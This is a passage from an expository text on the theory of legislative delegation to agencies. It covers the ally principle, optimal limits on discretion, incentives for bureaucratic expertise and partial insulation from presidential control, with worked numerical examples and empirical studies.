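If Congress lets an agency do as it likes, it can reverse a decision that goes too far only when the House, the Senate and the president all agree. An agency can therefore go well beyond what Congress wanted before it is overruled. Epstein and O'Halloran argue that Congress may for this reason write tighter limits into the law, which the courts will enforce. In their example, if the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 had limited benzene in workplaces to one part per million, the Secretary of Labor would have had little choice but to apply that limit.

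Epstein and O'Halloran also compare delegation with having Congress write the details itself, through committees that trade favours and often lack expertise. They liken the choice to a firm's decision to make a part or buy it from a supplier. Congress should delegate up to the point where the control it would lose by delegating a little more equals the committee waste it would avoid.

### When a range is the best kind of limit

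A legislature doesn't have to allow every policy below a ceiling. It could permit only a few separate options or ban policies in the middle of the range. In the uniform example, a ban in the middle only makes the legislature worse off. Suppose the law bans policies between 0.4 and 0.5. An agency that wanted 0.44 will choose 0.4, which is closer to what the legislature wants, but one that wanted 0.46 will choose 0.5, which is further away. These shifts are equally likely and cancel on average, so the only net effect is extra variation, which squared loss penalises.

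If low values of t were much more common than high ones, most of the shifts would be downward and the hole could help. So the best form of limit depends on how likely each value of t is, as well as on the preferences. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), Alonso and Matouschek give conditions under which a single unbroken range is best and show that they hold when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Their earlier paper, *Relational Delegation* (2004), studies a principal who deals with one agent after another. With a constant bias and squared losses, a simple threshold is best for almost any distribution of t if the bias is small.

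In 2013, Amador and Bagwell extended the conditions to a wide family of preferences beyond squared loss. Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025), in *Generalized Delegation*, add conditions under which separate options, alone or mixed with ranges, do better. Their examples include hospitals that ask volunteers to choose among fixed shifts and charities that suggest a few donation amounts.

Separate options are useful when the agency reacts too little to circumstances. Suppose the agency wants 0.35 + 0.3t. It agrees with the legislature when t is 0.5, but its preferred policy changes by only 0.3 for every change of 1 in the legislature's. Under full discretion the expected loss is 0.041, and no range can improve on that, because narrowing the range only makes the agency less responsive. If the law permits only 0.25 and 0.75, the agency picks 0.75 whenever t is above 0.5 and 0.25 otherwise, and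 the expected loss halves to 0.021.

Gaps in the permitted range are also useful when there are only a few possible circumstances. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) keeps Holmström's assumptions except that t takes one of several evenly spaced values. Suppose that t is 0, 0.5 or 1 with equal probability and that b is 0.3. The best unbroken range has a ceiling of 1 and a loss of 0.06. The best list has three options, at about 0.03, 0.57 and 1.03, and a loss of 0.002. Its gaps remove the compromises that a biased agency would otherwise choose. When t is 0, the agency wants 0.3, which is halfway between 0.03 and 0.57, so it gains nothing by choosing the higher option. The same is true when t is 0.5, because the agency wants 0.8, which is halfway between 0.57 and 1.03.

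Anesi and Seidmann give the example of a jury that would rather convict a defendant of something than acquit. If the evidence leaves only murder or innocence, a judge can refuse to let the jury compromise on manslaughter. They also cite an observation that agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission typically face yes-or-no choices. As the number of possible circumstances grows, the best list of permitted choices approaches Holmström's unbroken range.

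### The ally principle and its exceptions

The ally principle makes two separate claims, that a legislature should prefer an agency whose aims are closer to its own and that it should give such an agency more discretion. Both hold in the uniform example. As the bias rises from 0 to 0.5, the legislature's loss rises from 0 to 0.083 and the share of cases in which the agency gets exactly what it wants falls from 100 percent to zero.

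Holmström proved that, under fairly general conditions, agents whose preferences are closer to the principal's should get more discretion, provided that the limit is an unbroken range. That requirement matters when the options are finite. If the agency's bias, b, rises from 0.3 to 0.32 in the three-value example, the best options move to about 0.05, 0.59 and 1.05. The legislature is worse off, but the agency still has three options, so it has not lost any discretion. Anesi and Seidmann find that small increases in bias usually hurt the legislature without reducing the number of options. A further increase removes the highest option only at certain critical levels.

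A legislature can do better with a more capable official than with one whose preferences are closer to its own. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, reports Bendor and Meirowitz's finding that the legislature should choose the closest agent when all the candidates are fully informed, but not necessarily when some are more capable than others or when they are imperfectly informed. Suppose an unbiased official discovers t 40 percent of the time and otherwise settles on 0.5. The expected loss is 0.6 × 0.083, or 0.05. An expert with a bias of 0.25 who works under the best ceiling causes an expected loss of 0.042.

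Anesi and Seidmann show that when bias is moderate, a legislature can prefer a less expert official to a more expert one with the same bias. In the uniform case with b = 0.2, the legislature's loss with an expert is 0.029 under the best ceiling. Its loss is only 0.021 with an official who can tell only whether t is above or below 0.5 and who may choose only 0.25 or 0.75. If t is below 0.5, this official expects it to be 0.25 and so wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75. The official therefore picks the option the legislature prefers, and does so when t is above 0.5 as well. An expert given the same two options would choose 0.75 whenever t was above 0.3, although the legislature prefers 0.25 until t reaches 0.5. Evidence that political appointees know less than career officials therefore does not prove that presidents lose anything by appointing them.

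An agency may also contain people with different aims. In Jo's model, civil servants propose a policy and the agency head can change it, which takes time and effort. Suppose the legislature wants 0, the civil servants want 3, and the head overrides only proposals that are more than 1 away from what the head wants. The civil servants propose the policy nearest to 3 that the head will accept. That policy is 1 if the head wants 0, like the legislature, and 0 if the head wants −1. The legislature does better with the head who disagrees with it, because that head offsets the civil servants.

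Jo also describes work by Huber and McCarty on agencies with little capacity to carry out policy. In that work, a legislature gives more discretion to an agency with aims far from its own than to one with similar aims, though it would still rather work with the similar one.

How much discretion to grant also depends on the reason for granting it. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) models a legislature that offers a president choices because it fears a veto, and expertise plays no part. The legislature wants to spend 1, and spending stays at 0 if the president vetoes the bill. A bill that allows anything from 0.4 to 1 is more likely to survive than one that requires 1. A president who probably also wants high spending is less likely to veto the bill, so the legislature grants less discretion to a president whose preferences are closer to its own.

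The related uncertainty principle says that legislatures should delegate more when they are less sure which policy is right. It follows from the formula R − b but is less robust than the ally principle. Anesi and Seidmann construct a case with three possible values of t in which a riskier environment makes delegation less valuable. *Delegation of Regulation* (Kundu and Nilssen, 2017) studies a government that pays a firm to pollute less and a bureaucrat who skims off part of the payment. The bureaucrat therefore favours larger payments and too little pollution, and the government can respond by setting a minimum pollution level. A low minimum lets the bureaucrat treat high-cost and low-cost firms differently, while a high one forces the same level on both.

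Kundu and Nilssen find that a more self-interested bureaucrat should get less discretion, as the ally principle implies. The government is least certain when the firm is equally likely to have high or low costs, and the effect of reducing that uncertainty depends on which becomes more likely. If high costs become more likely, the government may tighten the limit, but if low costs do, the looser limit usually remains best.

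### Officials whose views are unknown

The analysis so far assumes that the legislature knows exactly how biased the agency is. In practice, a law applies to whoever holds the post, including people not yet appointed. *Delegation and Discretion* (Armstrong 1995) analyses a principal who knows only the odds of getting each kind of agent. Its example is a speed limit. Careful drivers could safely exceed it in good conditions, but it also has to restrain reckless drivers.

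The uniform example can include this. Suppose a proportion q of officials have bias b and the rest want exactly what the legislature wants. A slightly higher ceiling now changes the expected loss at the rate qb² − (1 − c)², so the best ceiling is

c = 1 − b√q.

With b = 0.5, a legislature that knew it was dealing with a biased official would allow no discretion and fix policy at 0.5. If only one official in four is biased, the best ceiling is 0.75. The loss is then 0.031, compared with 0.0625 under full discretion and 0.083 under none. Because of the biased official, the three trustworthy ones cannot set policy above 0.75 even when a higher policy is right. If half of officials are biased, the best ceiling falls to 0.65.

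Armstrong proves more generally that if one group of officials is more likely than another to want policies far from the principal's ideal, the principal should give that group a narrower range, one that lies entirely inside the other group's. The proof assumes that the principal considers only unbroken ranges. Armstrong also expected to show that a more variable environment calls for more discretion, but could not do so without strong further assumptions.

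Whether the law needs a floor, a ceiling or both depends on which mistakes the legislature fears. If officials can only err upward, a ceiling is enough. Armstrong suggests this may be why maximum prison sentences are more common than mandatory minimums, since legislators may worry more about harsh judges than lenient ones. The same reasoning applies to a regulator who sets a monopoly's prices and may favour either the firm or its customers, and to a central banker who may care more or less about inflation than the government does.

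Asking several officials and following their average recommendation, as Armstrong proposes, can also reduce the need for tight limits. If the officials' views scatter around the legislature's, the average will usually be closer to the legislature's view than any one official's, so the legislature can safely allow a wider range.

### Limits without known odds

All of these calculations assume that the legislature knows how likely each value of t is, but it may have no idea for a new technology or a new kind of market. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) look for the rule that minimizes the worst expected loss across all values of t between 0 and 1. This method doesn't need a prior, which is a starting set of probabilities.

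If the legislature must choose a single fixed set of options, He and colleagues find that it can do no better than giving the agency either full discretion or none. Under any rule that lets the agency respond to t, policy is off by at least the full bias b for some value of t, so the worst-case loss is at least b². Fixing policy at 0.5 has a worst-case loss of 0.25, when t is 0 or 1. Full discretion is therefore a best choice if b is at most 0.5, and no discretion is best if b is larger.

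This weakens the case for limited discretion less than it seems to. For a bias up to 0.5, the ceiling of 1 − b has a worst-case loss of exactly b², the same as full discretion, and it does better than full discretion if t turns out to be spread evenly.

The legislature can improve the guarantee by making the limits random. Suppose b is 0.5. With probability 1/3 the law fixes policy at 0.25, and with probability 2/3 it lets the agency choose anything from 0.5 to 1. The fixed policy does better when t is low, and the range does better when t is high. The worst expected loss of the mixture is 3/16, or 0.19, compared with 0.25 for either of the nonrandom rules.

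The best rule of all has three parts. There is a default policy that the agency may always choose, a gap of forbidden policies just above it, and then, usually, a range of higher policies whose floor and ceiling are random. The default is

b × (1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)),

and the worst expected loss is the square of this number. For b = 0.5 the default is 0.41, the gap runs up to 0.59 and the worst expected loss is 0.17. When t is 0 the agency wants 0.5, which is halfway across the gap, so it stays at the default. Without the gap, it would choose something slightly higher every time. As t rises, the agency comes to want a policy high enough to make crossing the gap worthwhile. The random limits stop it from counting on any particular high policy being available.

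He and colleagues show that an approval process can produce the same outcomes. The principal announces a randomly drawn floor, the agent decides whether to keep the default or apply for more, and a lottery decides whether the application succeeds. They compare this to how firms keep investment at a routine level until a project clears a hurdle, then release much larger sums. A legislature would find it hard to justify deciding an agency's powers by lottery, and the gain is small when the bias is small. At b = 0.25, the worst expected loss falls only from 0.0625 to 0.059. A law could more easily copy the default and the gap, for example by allowing a standard grant or a much larger one but nothing in between. But without the lottery, such a rule cannot reduce the worst-case loss below its level under full discretion.

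If the legislature knows only the largest bias an agency might have, the rule designed for that bias is still best. Knowing a little about the probabilities changes the best rule more. In related studies where the principal knows the average value of t, unbroken ranges, or lotteries over them, are again best.

### How much discretion legislatures grant

Epstein and O'Halloran measured discretion in 257 important federal laws passed between 1947 and 1992. For each law, they calculated the share of major provisions that gave authority to the executive branch, using the list of provisions in Congressional Quarterly, a publication that covers Congress. They then reduced this share in proportion to how many of 14 kinds of constraint the law contained, such as time limits, reporting requirements and public hearings. If 10 of a law's 40 provisions delegate authority, it starts with 0.25. If it has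 7 of the 14 kinds of constraint, it loses half of that and scores 0.125.

On average, 28 percent of provisions delegated authority, and the average discretion score was 0.18. Only nine laws scored above 0.5, and 25 delegated nothing, including the Internal Revenue Code of 1954, which had 71 major provisions, and the 1981 tax cut, which had 80. Laws on defence, health and the environment scored highest. The 1969 amendments to the military draft scored 1, meaning that every provision delegated authority and none of the 14 constraints applied. Scores drifted downward over the period because Congress delegated about as often as before but attached more constraints.

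The scores also fit the theory's predictions, though the differences are not large. When the president's party did not control both chambers of Congress, discretion was 0.04 lower, about a fifth of the average. It was about 0.02 lower for each extra 10 percentage points in the opposition's seat lead. Discretion was higher when the committee handling a law was further from its party's median, which fits the idea that Congress delegates to bypass unrepresentative committees. It was also higher when the committee held more hearings, which Epstein and O'Halloran take as a sign of complex subject matter. For an extra 24 hearings, one standard deviation, discretion was about 0.02 higher.

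The measure gives every provision equal weight, so a minor delegation counts as much as a sweeping one, and it doesn't record how far an agency could move policy. Party control is also only a stand-in for agreement between Congress and an agency. Jo notes that researchers lack a good measure of what agencies want, so tests of the ally principle are mostly indirect.

John Huber and Charles Shipan used a different measure in their 2002 book. They examined the wording of state laws in 1995 and 1996 on Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, and assumed that a more detailed law leaves officials less discretion. They conclude that legislatures delegate more under unified government. Jo urges caution. Their statistical model allows the effect of party control to vary with legislators' pay, so the total effect is the sum of two estimates, and its margin of error depends on the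 correlation between them. Huber and Shipan did not report that correlation, so readers cannot tell how firm the result is.

According to Jo, a third study, by Craig Volden, found no link between divided government and how state legislatures delegated powers over the main cash welfare programme for families from 1935 to 1996. The federal evidence shows a modest effect in line with the ally principle, but the state evidence is mixed.

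### The legislature's limit and the voters' limit

The best ceiling in the model is best for whoever sets it. Suppose that voters want t, the agency wants t + 0.25 and the legislature wants t + 0.1. From the legislature's point of view the agency's bias is only 0.15, and its best ceiling is 0.95, whereas the voters would choose 0.75. In general, if the legislature wants g more than the voters do, its best ceiling is

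1 − b + 2g.

When the legislature's preferred policy shifts, the ceiling shifts by twice as much, because a legislature that wants more spending also trusts a high-spending agency more. In the example, the voters' loss rises from 0.042 to 0.049. If the legislature wanted 0.1 less than the voters, it would set a ceiling of 0.55 and the voters' loss would be 0.054. Too little agency discretion can therefore hurt voters, just as too much can.

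Epstein and O'Halloran explain the pattern of delegation by assuming that legislators mainly want re-election. Legislators get little credit when planes land safely but are blamed after a crash, so Congress leaves airline safety to experts. Tax law is at least as technical, yet Congress writes it in detail because tax breaks for particular industries are valuable favours. Voters might well prefer more delegation on taxes. In Fox and Jordan's model, by contrast, legislators' wish for plausible deniability pushes them toward too much delegation.

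Campaign money is another reason for the two limits to differ. *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025) uses Epstein and O'Halloran's status quo and permitted departure, but assumes that Congress cares about an interest group's welfare as well as its own policy goals. When Congress gives the two similar weight, discretion is greatest if both Congress and the agency are close to the industry's position and the agency is less biased than Congress. If the agency is friendlier to industry than Congress is, Congress cuts discretion as its own bias grows, and neither result depends on what voters want.

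Epstein and O'Halloran disagree with critics of delegation who conclude from arguments like these that courts should force Congress to decide more itself. They argue that if legislators delegated mainly to escape hard choices, they would not write such detailed laws on taxes, Social Security and the minimum wage. A ban on broad delegation would also send decisions back to the committees, where favours to particular districts and industries are easiest to arrange. They cite the Smoot–Hawley tariff of 1930, which was so specific that it left little to officials, and for which the affected industries supplied many of the numbers. Their data show that Congress adjusts discretion to political conditions, but they have no measure of how much discretion voters would have chosen, so they cannot show that the adjustments were the right size.

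## How much discretion makes expertise worth acquiring

The ceiling of 1 − b is the best one for a legislature whose agency already knows the right policy. In practice, officials have to find it out by commissioning studies, inspecting factories or spending years on one programme. That work takes time and effort, and they gain from it only if they can use what they learn. Officials have little reason to learn more if politicians routinely reverse their decisions or leave them almost no choice. By granting discretion, a legislature can therefore reward expertise with influence over policy instead of money.

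### A ceiling when learning is costly

Suppose the official in the uniform example has a bias of 0.25 and doesn't know the right policy, t, at first. They can discover it through work that lowers their payoff by 0.05, in the same units as the loss from a bad policy. The legislature cannot see whether the official has done the work, so it cannot pay for the work directly.

An official who skips the work expects t to be 0.5 and so chooses 0.75, if the ceiling c allows it. The official's expected loss is then the variance of t, which is 1/12, or 0.083. An official who does the work gets exactly the policy they want unless t is above c − 0.25, and their expected loss is (1.25 − c)³ / 3. For a ceiling between 0.75 and 1.25, learning is therefore worth

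1/12 − (1.25 − c)³ / 3.

Under the ceiling of 0.75, learning is worth 0.042 to the official but costs 0.05, so the official learns nothing and always chooses 0.75. The legislature loses 0.146 (the variance of 0.083 plus 0.0625 for the bias), but would lose only 0.083 if it fixed policy at 0.5. A stricter ceiling makes learning less attractive: at 0.5, it would be worth 0.005.

A higher ceiling solves the problem. The gain from learning reaches 0.05 at

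c = 1.25 − (0.25 − 3 × 0.05)^(1/3) = 0.786.

The legislature should not raise the ceiling any further, because an informed official would only use the extra room to push policy higher. At this ceiling, the legislature's expected loss is 0.042, almost the same as if the official had known t all along. Full discretion would also lead the official to learn t, but the legislature's expected loss would be 0.0625.

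| Official's cost of learning | Best ceiling | Legislature's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.042 or less | 0.75 | 0.042 |
| 0.05 | 0.786 | 0.042 |
| 0.06 | 0.838 | 0.043 |
| 0.07 | 0.908 | 0.047 |
| 0.08 | 1.035 | 0.054 |
| 0.083 (1/12) | 1.25 | 0.0625 |

The official never wants a policy above 1.25, so a ceiling there has no effect. If learning costs more than 1/12, no amount of discretion makes it worthwhile for the official, and the legislature should go back to fixing policy at 0.5. The legislature should therefore give more discretion on harder questions, but only until the cost of learning reaches 1/12.

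These losses don't include the 0.05 for the official's work. If that work took time from other public duties, voters would bear the 0.05 as well, and their total loss of 0.092 would be larger than under a fixed policy.

### Forbidding the uninformed choice

*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) studies a version in which effort only raises the chance of learning t, so some officials try and fail. The legislature can then encourage effort either by raising the ceiling, which makes knowledge more useful, or by forbidding the policy that an uninformed official would choose, which makes being uninformed worse for the official.

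Suppose the ceiling is 0.85 and the law also forbids everything between 0.65 and 0.85. An uninformed official wants 0.75 and must choose a policy 0.1 away, which raises their expected loss from 0.083 to 0.093. The gap adds less than 0.001 to an informed official's expected loss, because it matters only when the policy they want falls inside it. The legislature also gains if the uninformed official chooses 0.65, since its expected loss in those cases falls from 0.146 to 0.106.

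When the agency is already informed and circumstances are evenly spread, a gap in the middle of the range only does harm. Ball and Gao prove that when the official must make an effort to learn t, a gap and a higher ceiling are best whenever the bias is at most 0.25, whatever the cost of effort. With a larger bias, the best rule can be a plain ceiling set below the uninformed official's favourite policy, or a low range plus one very high option that the official uses only on discovering that t is extremely high. In the example with a learning cost of 0.05 and certain success, a gap brings almost no benefit because the official never ends up uninformed.

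The gap also gives the legislature a reason to prefer an official who disagrees with it slightly. Suppose the official is unbiased and the law forbids everything between 0.4 and 0.6. When the official fails to learn, policy is 0.1 away from 0.5, which adds 0.01 to the legislature's loss. If the official has a bias of 0.03, the law can instead forbid everything between 0.43 and 0.63. An uninformed official then wants 0.53 and chooses 0.43, which adds only about 0.005 to the legislature's loss. When the official does learn, the bias adds 0.0009.

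This is another exception to the ally principle, though a narrow one. In Ball and Gao's numerical example, the most useful bias is never more than about 0.045, and bias is useful only if learning doesn't take too much effort.

Disagreement about the facts can be useful even when a minister and an adviser have the same goals. Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022), in *Optimally Biased Expertise*, consider a principal who already leans toward one option and an agent who can investigate more easily. Suppose a minister thinks an application deserves approval with probability 0.8. An adviser who agrees expects an investigation to change the decision one time in five. An adviser who puts the probability at 0.6 expects this two times in five, and so has more reason to investigate. The minister does best with an adviser who leans the same way, but less strongly. Senkov adds that picking such an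 adviser works better than restricting the adviser's choices, and that the results hold even if the adviser can only recommend.

### Slackers and zealots

The official in these examples already cares about policy and is in the job. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, ask who would take such a job, learn it and stay. Their model has two periods and two kinds of official. Zealots care about policy but have different policy goals from the legislature, while slackers care only about pay. The legislature cannot tell them apart, but it can see whether an official has become an expert. In each period it sets the range of policies the official may choose from.

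Acquiring expertise takes effort, and at least part of it is useless outside the agency. The effort can be worthwhile over two periods but not over one. Government also pays less than outside employers in the second period, which Gailmard and Patty think is realistic for senior managers and analysts. Slackers therefore never acquire expertise and always leave. Zealots may acquire it and stay if experts get enough say over policy to make up for the lower pay. Raising everyone's pay to match outside employers would keep the slackers too.

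Once an official has become an expert, giving them this discretion is in the legislature's own interest, so the legislature does not have to promise it in advance. This matters because it could easily break such a promise. Officials who have learned nothing should get no discretion, since they could use it only to move policy toward their own preferences. Newcomers may be of either kind, so they generally get an intermediate amount.

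Discretion will not persuade anyone to learn if they expect to lose the job before they can use it. Suppose that learning is worth 3 to a zealot in the first period. In the second, an expert with wider discretion does better by 5 than they would under an ignorant newcomer, but gives up 1 in pay by staying. Zealots who leave may also get an expert zealot as their successor, and so benefit from someone else's work. If one newcomer in five is a zealot, this chance is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The most that a zealot will pay to learn is therefore

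3 + (chance of keeping the job) × (5 − 1 − 0.6).

If learning costs 6, zealots learn only if their chance of keeping the job is above 88 percent. Neither tenure nor discretion is enough to motivate them on its own, because they don't value a secure job without influence, and influence next year is worth little to them if they will probably be gone.

The model has only two possible outcomes. In the first, which Gailmard and Patty call clerkship, officials carry out fixed instructions and neither acquire expertise nor stay in government. In the second, politicized competence, zealots become experts and stay. Neutral competence, the old ideal of experts who faithfully do what politicians want, cannot occur because neutral officials have no reason to become experts. The legislature therefore has to accept some bias to get expertise.

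Clerkship results if jobs are insecure, expertise is too hard to acquire, or government pay is too far below outside pay. The legislature may also be better off with clerkship if circumstances vary so little that expertise is hardly worth having, or if officials' goals are very different from its own. More surprisingly, clerkship also results if nearly everyone is a zealot. If nine newcomers in ten were zealots in the example, the expected benefit from a successor would be 2.7, and even a completely secure zealot would give up at most 4.3 to acquire expertise. Each zealot would rather take the higher outside wage and leave the work to the next zealot.

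Gailmard and Patty do not claim that reformers designed the American civil service for this purpose, and they note that general job security came from a series of executive orders, not from the Pendleton Act itself. In their model, the legislature cannot discipline officials for bad results, which rules out one obvious alternative to discretion. Politicians may also interfere after an official has invested in expertise. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) study agencies whose political overseers cannot commit to staying out, and find that well-chosen wages and promotion standards can partly make up for this. The right standards depend on whether private employers value the expertise.

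### Formal and real authority

Politicians can keep the legal right to decide everything and still leave most decisions to officials. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A president has formal authority over the executive branch but real authority over only a few of its decisions.

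In their model, a principal and an agent each try to find out which of several projects would be best for itself. The principal chooses the project if it succeeds, and otherwise does best to approve whatever the agent proposes, because a blind choice could be disastrous. The agent therefore has real authority when only the agent is informed. The more the principal finds out, the less the agent's research matters, so the agent does less of it.

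When a principal hands over formal authority, the agent can no longer be overruled and so works harder, but the principal loses control over the outcome. Aghion and Tirole conclude that principals should delegate decisions that matter little to them and a lot to the agent, and keep those they are already well informed about.

Closer supervision discourages effort when an official's job is to discover what should be done, but it improves behaviour when everyone knows in advance what the wrong action is, as with embezzlement or tax evasion.

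### When the middle is worst

If too much control kills initiative and too little loses control of policy, a moderate amount might seem best. In the simplest version of Aghion and Tirole's model it can be the worst. Suppose a politician learns which project is best with probability E, at no cost, and then imposes it. That project is worth 1 to the politician, and the official's favourite is worth a on average. The official gains 1 from carrying out their own favourite and finds it with probability e, at a cost of e²/2. The official's effort affects the outcome only if the politician doesn't know the answer, so e = 1 − E. The politician's payoff is

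E + (1 − E) × e × a = E + a(1 − E)².

With a = 0.9, the payoff is 0.9 if the politician never intervenes (E = 0) and 1 if the politician always does (E = 1). In between, it falls to a minimum of about 0.72 near E = 0.44. The last term is squared because a little more control makes the official work less and also reduces the share of decisions in which that work is useful. Near full control, the official does almost no work, so the politician loses little by intervening more.

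A middle value of E is the worst choice only if the official's aims are close enough to the politician's. If a is 0.5 or less, the payoff keeps rising from E = 0 to E = 1, so full control is best.

A politician with a = 0.9 must know the answer in more than 89 percent of cases before control beats complete autonomy. Few could know that much about a whole agency's work. A politician who can know the answer only half the time gets 0.9 by staying out, 0.725 by always acting on that knowledge, and less than 0.9 by acting on it only sometimes. If learning the answer takes more effort, the payoff from every level of control falls and the payoff from autonomy doesn't change, so partial control still isn't the best choice.

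The ceiling example gave the opposite answer partly because the official either learned everything or learned nothing. The legislature could tighten the limit without reducing the official's effort until learning stopped being worthwhile. In this model, every intervention, including the first, reduces that effort.

### Paying a price to overrule

A moderate amount of discretion can be best if overruling an official is difficult and some decisions matter much more than others. Under what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the official can act without prior approval, and the principal reverses a decision only when a lot is at stake, because doing so is difficult. They compare this with a president whose authority a legislature can take away only by impeachment.

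Suppose one decision in ten is worth 8.2 to the politician and the rest are worth 0.2 each, so the average is still 1. The official doesn't know in advance which decisions are important. The politician can know the right answer 80 percent of the time, and a is still 0.9.

| Cost of overruling | What the politician overrules | Official's effort | Politician's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every decision they know about | 0.20 | 0.84 |
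| 0.3 | Important decisions they know about | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Prohibitive | Nothing | 1.00 | 0.90 |

An intervention cost of 0.3 exceeds the value of any ordinary decision, so the politician leaves those decisions to the official, who knows this. The politician intervenes in only 8 percent of decisions, all of them from the group that accounts for 82 percent of the value. This intermediate level of insulation is best for the politician.

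The result depends on how unequal the stakes are. If every decision were worth 1, a cost of 0.3 would not stop the politician from overruling. The official would still make an effort of only 0.20, and the cost would reduce the politician's payoff to 0.60.

Without such a cost, a politician who promises to interfere only in important matters will be tempted to break the promise whenever they know of a better option. Aghion and Tirole suggest two other ways to make the promise believable. A superior who deals with many subordinates over time can build a reputation for leaving small matters alone. A superior can also take on too many subordinates to supervise properly. In their model, the best size for an organisation always overloads the person at the top, because subordinates then expect their work to affect decisions.

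### Seeing the results but not the work

Officials who want to keep their jobs have another reason to make an effort, and its strength depends on what their superiors can see. *Motivating Careerists* (Liu 2026) models an official who knows whether a proposed reform is good, decides whether to launch it and then chooses how hard to work on it. A bad reform always fails, and a good one succeeds with a probability equal to the effort. Some officials share their superior's aims, and the others prefer the status quo to any reform. The superior always sees whether the official launched a reform, and keeps officials who seem to share the superior's aims.

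Suppose half of all reforms are good. A success is worth 1 to the superior, a failure −1 and the status quo 0. Keeping the job is worth 5 to the official, and effort e lowers the official's payoff by 4e².

If the superior sees only the decision, every official launches a reform, good or bad, because they would lose their job if they refused. Those who share the superior's aims and have a good reform make an effort of 0.25, and the others make none.

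If the superior also sees the result, it makes sense to keep officials whose reforms succeed and replace everyone else, since officials who share the superior's aims try harder and succeed more often. Officials then launch only good reforms. Those who share the superior's aims make an effort of 0.875, and the others still make an effort of 0.625. But an official who rightly turns down a bad reform loses the job.

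If the superior sees the effort too, this incentive disappears. A superior who has watched someone work hard on a reform will want to keep them even if it fails through bad luck, so the official's job depends on looking diligent rather than on succeeding. In one kind of equilibrium, officials with the right aims and a good reform work so hard that nobody else would imitate them, and all others keep the status quo. In the other, every official launches a reform and puts the same effort into it, whether it is good or bad.

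| What the superior sees | Payoff if 70% share the superior's aims | Payoff if 30% do |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | −0.83 | −0.93 |
| Decision and result | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Everything, first equilibrium | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Everything, second equilibrium | 0 at best | 0 at best |

These payoffs include only the reform itself. If the superior also cares a lot about finding officials with the right aims for the future, seeing everything becomes more attractive to her, provided the first equilibrium occurs. Liu shows that seeing only the decision is always worst, while the ranking of the other two depends on circumstances.

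Liu applies this to Chinese local officials, who sometimes launch showy reforms to win promotion and then neglect them. One proposed remedy is to judge officials on both their efforts and their long-term results. Liu doubts that a government would punish a visibly loyal and hard-working official for failing, and argues that judging by results is believable only if officials also have some protection from inspection.

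The official in this model chooses the policy freely, and "moderate oversight" refers only to what the superior can see. Liu also considers a superior who takes the decision back and orders the reform without knowing whether it is good. Ordering the reform works better than moderate oversight only if few officials share the superior's aims, the reform is probably good, the superior can force officials to carry it out well, and finding the right officials for the future matters little.

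## Partial insulation as protection against swings in policy

Unlike the earlier arguments for giving officials some freedom, Stephenson's argument for partial insulation does not rely on expertise. The agency in the model knows no more than the president and ignores voters, while presidents agree with the median voter on average. Although these assumptions strongly favour presidential control, the voter still does better if changing the agency's policy takes the president some effort.

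### Why errors on opposite sides do not cancel

Legal scholars who favour presidential control often argue that the president is the official who answers to a national majority. One of them, Steven Calabresi, conceded in 1995 that a president can be out of touch with voters on a particular issue. But he argued that the business cycle almost guarantees that both parties will hold the presidency some of the time, so "over time these divergences will tend to cancel each other out".

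Stephenson replies by comparing two archers. One misses by ten inches to the left half the time and ten inches to the right the other half. The other always hits two inches to the right of the bull's-eye. The first archer's average shot is perfect, but the second comes closer every time. Presidents resemble the first archer, because Republicans are usually more conservative than the median voter and Democrats more liberal. Voters live under one president's policy at a time, so they never experience the average.

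The archer example shows only that a biased agency can do better than a president who is right on average. To see why sharing power can do better than either alone, suppose that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates American workplaces, wants to eliminate cancer deaths in an industry whatever the cost. A Democratic president would accept one death a year and a Republican two. If insulation, s, is 1/3, each president moves the agency two thirds of the way to the president's preferred policy, and the outcomes are 2/3 of a death a year and 4/3. If s is 1/2, they are 1/2 and 1. The gap between the two presidents' policies shrinks from 1 with no insulation to 2/3 and then to 1/2. Each further step away from the agency's position is harder to achieve than the last, so the president who wants the larger change falls further short of it.

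### The best level of insulation

As before, policy is (1 − s) times the president's ideal point plus s times the agency's. The president's ideal point is the voter's plus an error that averages zero and has variance σ². The agency starts at a distance b from the voter. After the agency is set up, the voter's own ideal point shifts by an amount that averages zero and has variance ρ². The president's ideal point follows this shift, but the agency's does not. The gap between policy and what the voter wants is therefore

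(1 − s) × president's error + s × (b − voter's shift).

Squaring this gives two squared terms and a product of the two parts. If the president's error is independent of the voter's shift, the product averages zero, and the voter's expected loss is

L(s) = (1 − s)²σ² + s²B, where B = b² + ρ².

A small increase in insulation changes the loss at the rate −2(1 − s)σ² + 2sB. At s = 0 the rate is −2σ², so the first bit of insulation always helps unless presidents match the voter perfectly. At s = 1 it is 2B, so the first bit of presidential influence over an autonomous agency helps too, unless the agency never strays from what voters want. The two terms balance at

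s = σ² / (σ² + B),

where the expected loss is

σ²B / (σ² + B).

This is lower than both σ², the loss under full political control, and B, the loss under full autonomy. A statistician combines two independent measurements of the same thing in the same way, giving more weight to the more accurate one without ignoring the other.

Stephenson applies the argument to the share of the Justice Department's enforcement budget that goes to immigration cases. The median voter wants 3 percent and the department's career staff want 2 percent. A Democratic president wants 1 percent, a Republican president wants 5 percent, and each party wins half the time. So σ² is 4 and B is 1, and the best level of insulation is 4/5. The last two columns of the table give the voter's average loss, measured first by squared loss and then by distance, where a miss of 2 is only twice as bad as a miss of 1.

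| Insulation s | Policy under Democrat | Policy under Republican | Squared loss | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 1.67 | 3 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 4/5 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

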